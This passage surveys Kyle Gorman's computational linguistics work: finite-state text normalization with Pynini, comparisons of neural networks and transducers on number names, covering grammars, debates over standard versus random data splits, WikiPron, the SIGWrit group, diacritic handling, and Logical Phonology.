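Gorman and Sproat's book teaches finite-state theory together with the Pynini library. It starts with formal languages, automata and semirings, then introduces Pynini, followed by two chapters on algorithms. Later chapters apply this material to rewrite rules, to word structure in Russian, Tagalog and Yowlumne, and to practical tasks such as spelling correction. The last chapter discusses the future of finite-state methods alongside neural networks.

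Aniello De Santo, a linguist at the University of Utah, reviewed the book favorably in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. De Santo thinks recent teaching material on finite-state methods is scarce, and especially likes how the book presents an algorithm first as a mathematical definition, then as a drawn automaton, and then as working code. The review's minor complaints are that a few algorithms needed a step-by-step example and that the dense passage on semirings could have explained more intuitively how a path's weight relates to the well-formedness of a string.

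Maxwell, who installed the software and built a Tzeltal grammar with it, was more critical, arguing that the book mainly serves programmers and has too few linguistic examples. For instance, the book never mentions whole-word reduplication, which finite-state tools generally handle badly. Pynini users can do it easily because Python can copy a string of any length, so the book omits one of the library's advantages.

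Maxwell also found that Pynini's paradigm library, which builds tables of a word's inflected forms, failed on agglutinating languages. Such languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Tzeltal, string several affixes together in one word. Sproat confirmed the problem and replied that Pynini has other ways to generate these words. That is a fair defense of Pynini, but it doesn't help readers of the book, which Maxwell says doesn't cover agglutination.

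Maxwell's review also expresses a reservation about transducers in general. Phonologists describe sounds by their features and write rules that apply to every sound sharing a feature. A transducer works with characters, so Gorman's Finnish rule has to define the back vowels by listing *u*, *o* and *a*. Maxwell thinks giving up features is worth it for software that has to recognize and produce the words of a language. But a list of letters is much less satisfying as a model of what speakers know, the subject of Gorman's dissertation.

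### Learning number names from 300 examples

Gorman and Sproat compared neural networks with transducers on number names in a 2016 study, before considering in the book whether the networks would replace transducers. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one symbol at a time, on 22 million Russian numbers marked for case and gender. Its error rate on new numbers was below one in 10,000. It apparently never got a Russian ending wrong, but it read 9801 as 9701 in grammatically correct Russian, which is the worst kind of mistake for a speech system. Google had 22 million examples only because it already had a hand-built grammar to generate them.

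The two researchers then dropped the case endings and compared two networks with a transducer that a program had induced from examples. They tested all three on 1,000 Russian numbers.

| Training examples | First network | Network with attention | Induced transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 9,000 | 99.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.8% |

All of the transducer's errors were wrong word forms, and it never gave the wrong number. With 300 examples it also scored 100 percent in English, Georgian and Khmer.

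It needs so few examples because it treats a number name as arithmetic with the plus and times signs left out. French *quatre-vingt-dix-sept* means "four twenty ten seven". The program lists the ways of combining those four numbers. Adding them all gives 41, and 4 + 20 + 10 × 7 gives 94, but 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 gives 97, which matches the digits. From this the program learns to multiply four by twenty and add the rest. It skips ambiguous cases such as *two hundred two*, where 2 × 100 + 2 and 2 + 100 × 2 both give 202, and learns the pattern from clearer ones. It can also group words into classes such as teens and powers of ten, so after seeing *thirteen thousand* and *fourteen million* it can produce *fourteen thousand*.

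The transducer had a large advantage because Gorman and Sproat gave it, but not the networks, the meaning of every basic number word and the knowledge that number names are built from sums and products. For Georgian and Russian, it also used a language model that they built from the 9,000-example set to choose among word forms, so those two results did not come from 300 examples alone. They acknowledged that some other network might do better. But the basic words are easy to look up, and any native speaker can supply 300 examples, which makes the method practical for languages with little data.

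### Covering grammars

Context matters for most text normalization problems besides numbers. *Minimally Supervised Written-to-Spoken Text Normalization* (Wu, Gorman and Sproat, 2016) describes one approach, in which a hand-built grammar lists the possible readings of a token and a statistical model picks the best one in context. Gorman's Google page describes a similar combination of rules and machine learning for words such as *lead*, whose pronunciation depends on the meaning. The combination was more accurate than either method alone, and Google used the two best systems for all its US English speech synthesis.

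The 2019 study applied this idea to neural networks. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues trained them on about 10 million tokens each of English and Russian Wikipedia, using readings from Kestrel, Google's rule-based system. The best English model got 99.84 percent of tokens right, but most tokens are ordinary words or punctuation that need no normalization. On numbers, dates, measures and similar tokens, it got 98.3 percent right. The errors included reading "3cm" as *three kilometers*.

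To block such errors, they used "covering grammars", which list every reasonable reading of a token and leave the choice to the network. For "3 kg", the grammar allows only *three kilogram* and *three kilograms*. The network produces its answer one word at a time, and at each step the program removes any word that would not continue one of the allowed readings. Writing a covering grammar is easier than writing a full one because it doesn't have to specify which reading is right.

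The researchers also learned most of the grammar from data by extending the 2016 method to dates, measures and money. The program extracts the pattern of month, *the*, ordinal and year from "Jan 4, 1999" and its spoken form, *January the fourth nineteen ninety nine*, and can then read "March 5, 2012". It keeps only patterns that occur at least 50 times, to avoid learning from flukes.

On the standard English test set the grammars made almost no difference. They helped much more on newer data from a public competition, in which Google had changed how it divided measures into tokens. Zhang and colleagues' error analysis counts the cases where the network gave a different answer with the grammar than without it:

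| Type of token (English) | Errors, network alone | Errors, with covering grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | 453 | 75 |
| Cardinal numbers | 49 | 15 |
| Dates | 24 | 4 |
| Money | 18 | 4 |

Overall accuracy rose only from 99.17 to 99.22 percent, but the remaining errors were much less harmful. The network alone had rendered "45 minutes" as *forty five millimeters*, but with the grammar it produced *forty five minute*. Only one of the 75 remaining measure errors was unrecoverable, in which "4 kg" became *four grams*.

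The combined system had an error rate of about 0.28 percent on hand-corrected text, compared with an estimated 0.67 percent for Kestrel. The researchers still did not consider the problem solved. Nothing constrains the network when a token falls outside the covering grammar, and in rare cases it replaced an ordinary word with an unrelated one, reading *but* as *Sunday*, a kind of error Kestrel never made.

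Gorman and Sproat continued to work together on related problems. In *Structured Abbreviation Expansion in Context* (Gorman, Kirov and colleagues, 2021), they and two Google colleagues studied how to recover the full words behind abbreviations that people make up as they type.

### What language models changed

In 2022 Sproat publicly challenged the field to build a purely neural normalizer that made no unrecoverable errors. The first serious answer was *A Chat About Boring Problems* (Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a few dozen examples and tested it on 7,551 sentences. GPT-4 made 108 errors and Kestrel made 174, but nine of GPT-4's errors were unrecoverable, compared with one of Kestrel's. *PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that a prompted language model had lower word error rates than a production system in all eight languages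 tested.

Sproat, now at the Japanese company Sakana AI, has since returned to the challenge. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six languages so that no model could have seen their number names. They gave each model only about 45 examples for most of the languages, then tested it on 500 new numbers in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages, and its apparent errors in the other two came from a bug in the researchers' own grammar. They had meant to give only the multiplier *one* a special position, as some West African languages do, but their rule applied to every multiplier that began with the digit 1, whereas the model had inferred the more natural system.

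Li and Sproat consider the number-name problem solved within the bounds of that test. A general-purpose model now does with far fewer examples what Gorman and Sproat's networks could not do with 300. But a test of 500 numbers would probably miss an error that occurred once in 1,000, and that rate would still matter to a service that reads millions of numbers. The 2016 transducer for Russian took up about a megabyte, whereas Li and Sproat presume that Opus has trillions of parameters. They would like a learning method that gets the same result without such resources.

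Speed is also a concern for spoken assistants. In an experiment in *Ready to Speak* (2026), using a language model to normalize another model's answer doubled the total processing time. Training the answering model to write speakable text worked nearly as well and needed no second step. This could make normalization unnecessary for text that an assistant writes, but web pages and messages written by people would still need it.

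Developers still write grammars. In *Tha*, Yath (2026), a developer at Cambodia's Digital Government Committee, describes a new open-source normalizer for Khmer built on Pynini 2.1.7. Yath chose transducers because neural models still occasionally misread numbers, but did not compare Tha with a language model. Two larger toolkits, NeMo and WeTextProcessing, also use Pynini, and Gorman co-wrote a 2021 paper on NeMo.

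Khmer has no spaces between words, so Tha uses weights in the tropical semiring to find numbers, dates and prices. Each character of plain text has a weight of 1, while a whole number, date or price has a fixed weight below 1. A five-character price therefore has a weight of 5 as plain text and less than 1 as a price, and Tha selects the path with the lowest total weight. Normalizing a typical sentence takes 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop.

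Tha's output matched that of Google's older Khmer grammar on all 274 test numbers, apart from the spelling of *seven*. When turning spoken forms back into digits, it changed 158 of 2,906 sentences, and Yath judged 153 of the changes correct. The last syllable of the Khmer word for "buffalo" is also the word for "three", which led to an error that the rules can't catch. Tha normally leaves a single number word unchanged, but in a dictionary entry where "buffalo" is followed by *riel*, also the name of Cambodia's currency, it turned that syllable into a 3.

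## The CUNY Graduate Center: teaching, evaluation, phonology and the Wellformedness blog

Gorman kept the Google job after taking a linguistics post at the CUNY Graduate Center, and was publishing from there by July 2019. Gorman was then an assistant professor and co-directed the master's program that they now direct. Much of Gorman's research from these years concerns how computational linguists decide that one system is better than another.

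### Standard splits

To compare two systems, researchers usually train both on one part of a dataset and score them on another part. For well-known datasets, successive papers reuse the same division, the standard split. If M is the measure of performance and G_test is the test part, system S₁ beats system S₂ whenever

M(G_test, S₁) > M(G_test, S₂)

however small the difference is. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, raised two worries about this. The difference may be luck. And after years of work on the same test sentences, researchers may have found methods that suit those sentences in particular, especially since few experiments that fail to beat the record get published. The paper, written with a former OHSU colleague, won an outstanding paper award at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

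McNemar's test deals with the first worry. It compares two systems on the words that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems are equally good, each should be right on about half of these words, as with coin tosses. The probability that a particular system would be right on 60 or more out of 100 such words is then about 3 percent. The test is easy to run, but Gorman and Bedrick cite a survey of 2017 publications in which most papers did not use an appropriate test.

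Gorman and Bedrick chose part-of-speech tagging for the experiment, which means labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The data were about 1.17 million words and punctuation marks from the *Wall Street Journal*, labeled by hand for a collection called the Penn Treebank. They picked nine taggers, each with the best reported performance of its time. Three would not compile or run properly. The other six ranged from TnT (2000), a simple probabilistic model, to Flair (2018), a neural network.

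On the standard split, the six taggers scored at or close to their published accuracies and ranked in the published order, each significantly more accurate than the one before. Gorman and Bedrick then made 20 random splits of the sentences, with 80 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for testing, and retrained the taggers on each. They did the same with OntoNotes, in which one experienced annotator had relabeled much of the same text. The last two columns below show on how many of the 20 random splits the newer tagger was significantly more accurate.

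| Comparison | Accuracy on the standard split | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, then Collins (2002) | 96.46%, 97.14% | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, then LAPOS (2011) | 97.14%, 97.22% | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, then Stanford (2011) | 97.22%, 97.35% | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, then NLP4J (2016) | 97.35%, 97.42% | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, then Flair | 97.42%, 97.74% | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held across the 40 random splits. The clear exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, which was significant on only one split. The Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on 16 splits, 14 of them in OntoNotes. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that it had overfit to the standard split.

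The size of a tagger's lead on the standard split did not reliably predict whether the lead would hold up on random splits. The Stanford tagger led LAPOS by 0.13 percentage points on the standard split, almost twice NLP4J's lead over the Stanford tagger, but NLP4J's smaller lead was the one that held up on nearly every random split. However, Gorman and Bedrick measured NLP4J's accuracy at 97.42 percent, while its developer had reported 97.64, so most of its published improvement over the Stanford tagger disappeared even before they tried random splits.

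They also found that many of the sentences on which the taggers disagreed most were headlines. Several taggers rely on capital letters to spot names, so headlines that capitalize almost every word mislead them. For "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", five of the six labeled *Chicken* as a name, and only Flair got the whole sentence right. An imaginary tagger that was right whenever any of the six was right would have beaten Flair by 1.16 points, nearly as much as the field had gained since TnT.

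Gorman and Bedrick recommend that anyone who wants to firmly establish a new record add significance tests on random splits, with a correction for running many tests. Retraining Flair 20 times took so much computing that they doubted many researchers could do the same, and nobody would train a large language model from scratch 20 times to rank it against other models.

In *Is the Best Better?* (2020), Szymański and Gorman replaced the significance test with a Bayesian model. The model uses repeated cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the probability that one system is better, that the other is, or that the difference is too small to matter. For accuracy on individual words, it estimated a probability above 80 percent that LAPOS and the Stanford tagger are practically equivalent, and about 80 percent that Flair beats NLP4J.

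### Objections to random splits

A random split puts sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets, but real users bring text from articles the system has never seen. Gorman and Bedrick noticed this overlap when the taggers scored slightly higher on random splits. In the standard split, the word *asbestos* occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set, an imbalance that random splits rarely produce.

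Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) made this the center of their reply, *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. On seven tasks, including tagging, headline writing and emoji prediction, they compared scores from several kinds of split with scores on new data of the same general kind. Besides random splits, they tried a test set of the longest sentences and one as unlike the training set as possible. They measured each system by the share of a simple baseline's errors that it removed. On one task, detecting whether two neighboring words had been swapped, the system removed about 80 percent of the errors on random splits and 45 percent on new data.

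Across the seven tasks, the mean squared difference between estimated performance and performance on new data was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the long-sentence splits and 0.011 for the deliberately dissimilar ones. Even the estimates from the harder splits were often too optimistic. Søgaard and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include several independently collected test sets, or biased splits when that isn't possible.

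Inflated scores do not invalidate Gorman and Bedrick's proposal, because its purpose was to rank systems. If random splits inflate two taggers' scores equally, the better tagger still ranks higher. But Søgaard and colleagues also found a case in which random splits favored the version of a tagger that did worse on new data. Removing one layer from their tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but significantly raised its score on new data from 0.927 to 0.930.

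This is a single comparison, and one could object that the new data, which came from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, was a different kind of text. Søgaard and colleagues anticipated this objection. A simple classifier could tell the Xinhua sentences from the Penn Treebank's development sentences 69 percent of the time, but it could also tell the development sentences from the test sentences 64 percent of the time. Søgaard and colleagues direct the same criticism at the Bayesian method, since Szymański and Gorman say that its estimates hold only if the datasets are representative.

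Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, studied rankings more systematically, and their results favor random splits. The task was to divide words into meaningful parts, as in *avocado* + *s*. They used 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered, with datasets ranging from 595 words for Hupa, a language of Northern California, to 10,040 for Zulu. For each language they set aside between 10 and 50 percent of the words as new data. They split the rest into training and test words, either at random or to make the two sets as different as possible, and trained four models.

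The rankings from random splits carried over to the new data more consistently. Their scores were also close to those on the new data, whereas the dissimilar splits made every model look much worse than it did on the new data. But the "new" words came from the same datasets as the others, which gives random splits an advantage. Liu and Dorr would have preferred data from other domains but could not find any for these languages.

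The two studies are compatible. Random splits seem to be a good way to find out which system performs better on new text from the same source. A news agency choosing a tagger for its own reports would do better to label a few hundred of its own sentences and test on those.

Errors in the answer key can also distort an evaluation. In 2019 Gorman and five colleagues examined the mistakes that the two best systems in a competition on inflecting words, such as producing *hugged* from *hug*, made in twelve languages. Nearly a quarter of the apparent errors were errors in the reference data. Many of the others involved properties that spelling does not reveal, such as whether a noun is animate, and some forms were unpredictable.

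With Sabrina Mielke and others, Gorman followed up on a study of European languages that had suggested complex word structure makes a language harder for language models. They extended the comparison to Bible translations in 69 languages and could not reproduce this result. Much simpler statistics of the text seemed to account for the difficulty. In 2024, with Adam Wiemerslage and Katharina von der Wense, Gorman tested the belief that transformers, the networks behind current language models, depend more on their training settings than an older kind of network does. On two tasks that work letter by letter, transformers were slightly more sensitive overall. Contrary to a common belief, they were not especially sensitive to batch size, the number of examples processed at once.

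### WikiPron and the shared tasks

Grapheme-to-phoneme conversion predicts a word's pronunciation from its spelling, which lets a speech system handle words missing from its pronunciation dictionary. Training a program to do this requires a pronunciation dictionary, and many languages have no good one in digital form. Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers, contains pronunciations for many languages, but they are scattered across its pages.

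In 2020, Jackson Lee, Gorman and six colleagues released WikiPron, an open-source command-line tool for collecting pronunciation data. They used it to build a database of 1.7 million pronunciations from 165 languages, and checked that the data were usable by training spelling-to-pronunciation models on them.

The database made it possible for Gorman and five colleagues to organize a shared task in 2020, a competition in which every team gets the same data and the organizers compare the results. Nine teams submitted 23 systems. The best system's word error rate, averaged over the languages, was 18 percent lower than that of strong neural baselines. A reduction of that size would take 20 wrong words in 100 down to about 16.

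A second round in 2021 had more languages, better quality control, a stronger baseline and separate contests for different amounts of training data. Four teams entered 13 systems. The best improvements over the baseline were 11 percent with plentiful data and 4 percent with little, down from 18 percent in the first round, presumably partly because the baseline was stronger.

Like other shared tasks, these tasks ranked systems on a fixed split of the data, a practice Gorman had criticized in 2019. But the organizers of the 2020 task also published the complete output of every system, a first for the workshop that hosted it. They did this to help others analyze errors, but the outputs also let anyone run significance tests, which can't be done from a table of scores alone.

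The *Proceedings of the Third Workshop on Computation and Written Language* (2026), which Gorman edited, include a study of conversion models that draw on several pronunciation dictionaries. Combining good expert dictionaries cut the word error rate by 11.26 percentage points, or 22 percent in relative terms, but adding noisy crowd-sourced ones could make the models worse.

### SIGWrit and the study of writing

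Pronunciation dictionaries connect writing with speech, and Gorman thinks the field often confuses the two. In a 2023 paper, Gorman and Sproat describe two myths that many computational linguists tacitly accept. One is that writing is language itself. The other is that Chinese, Japanese and Korean writing is ideographic, meaning that the characters stand directly for ideas.

They presented the paper at the first Workshop on Computation and Written Language. An ACL special interest group, SIGWrit, formed afterward to promote research on written language and its relationship to speech and sign. Its 2024 annual report lists 53 members, with Sproat as temporary president and Gorman, a cofounder, as temporary secretary-treasurer. Gorman is now president. SIGWrit sponsored further workshops in Turin in 2024 and on Mallorca in May 2026.

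In *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, Gorman and Pinter (2024) discuss a problem that arises when programmers are careless with accents, dots, vowel signs and other marks attached to letters. The paper appeared at an ACL conference in 2025. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows two encodings of the same marked letter. For example, *é* can be stored as one character or as *e* followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a program comparing them will treat them as different. Standard software can convert all text to one form, a step called Unicode normalization, but many people skip it.

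A collection of parsed Hindi sentences used in a 2017 competition contains the word for "flood" in both encodings. Gorman and Pinter trained an existing parser on the collection as it was, and again after normalization. With normalization, the parser attached 87.38 percent of words correctly and with the right grammatical label, up from 87.09 percent. The main text gives one pair of scores on the competition's test set and no significance test, which is less than Gorman and Bedrick asked of other researchers. The size of the gain hardly affects the case for normalization, though, because the step takes almost no effort and removes a distinction that no reader can see.

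Their second recommendation, to stop deleting diacritics, is more contentious. Deleting them is attractive because language models break text into pieces called tokens, and diacritics that were rare in the training data produce many extra tokens. Gorman and Pinter counted the tokens in one sentence each of Spanish, Arabic and Hebrew, with and without diacritics.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hebrew |
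|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 63, then 62 | 62, then 28 | 98, then 42 |
| Multilingual BERT | 61, then 60 | 47, then 12 | 58, then 20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 57, then 56 | 77, then 26 | 42, then 17 |

Writers of Arabic and Hebrew normally leave out vowel marks except in religious and teaching materials, so this problem does not affect most text in those languages. In Greek the marks are part of ordinary spelling, and deleting them merges words such as *νόμος* ("law") and *νομός* ("county"). GreekBERT's developers trained it on text without accents, and Gorman and Pinter suggest this may be why it does poorly at analyzing word forms.

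Their other examples are mixed. One medical model did better on Romanian without diacritics, which is how people often type it. A translation system translated one Russian verb correctly only without its stress mark, and another only with it. These cases support the claim that inconsistent treatment causes trouble more than they support a general rule against deleting diacritics. Gorman and Pinter accept that deletion makes sense for some applications.

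They think that models handle diacritics badly because developers removed them from the training text. To illustrate the problem, they asked ChatGPT in February 2025 to add vowel marks to a Hebrew news article. It made errors, left out some marks and changed some of the letters. One article is weak evidence about the cause, or about newer models. A more systematic study in the 2026 workshop proceedings measured how complex diacritic use is in 24 collections of text from 15 languages. The models it tested were less accurate at restoring missing marks where diacritic use was more complex, so part of the difficulty may lie in the writing systems.

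Abbreviations are another feature of writing that speech technology has to deal with. In 2024 Gorman and Brian Roark classified the ways in which people form them in more than 50 languages, dialects and scripts, because earlier classifications had relied mostly on English. Gorman's 2021 study with Google colleagues, which concerned abbreviations that people invent as they type, had used what engineers call a noisy channel. For a short form *a*, the program chooses the full word *w* that maximizes

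P(w in this context) × P(a | w)

The first factor comes from a language model and is higher for words that fit the sentence. The second comes from a model of how people shorten words. For "see you tmrw", *tomorrow* scores high on both.

In a 2026 single-author paper, Gorman tested large language models on the same task, using both prompting and further training. They did substantially better than the noisy-channel models he had helped build and had presented in 2021 as strong baselines.

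### Logical Phonology and the blog

Gorman has also returned to phonological theory. Since 2023, Gorman and Charles Reiss, a linguist at Concordia University in Montreal, have published a series of papers, most of them on an approach called Logical Phonology. According to this theory, the mental grammar represents each sound as a set of abstract features with values, such as +voiced, and phonological rules are simple logical operations on those sets. No rule can refer to how hard a sound is to pronounce or hear, which is why proponents call the theory substance-free. Turkish nouns show how it can handle apparent exceptions. The last consonant of *kanat* "wing" becomes *d* in *kanadı*, but *sanat* "art" keeps its *t* in *sanatı*, and *etüd* "study" has a *d* everywhere. Suppose the last consonant of *kanat* is stored in memory without a value for voicing, and the rules only fill in missing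 values, −voiced at the end of a syllable and +voiced elsewhere. The rules then produce both forms of *kanat* and leave the other two words unchanged, so the grammar needs no list of exceptions. The theory is not meant to explain why some sound patterns are much more common than others, which its proponents attribute to language change and to how children learn.

Gorman has a blog, Wellformedness, and links to it from their homepage. The name comes from the notion of acceptability central to Gorman's dissertation.
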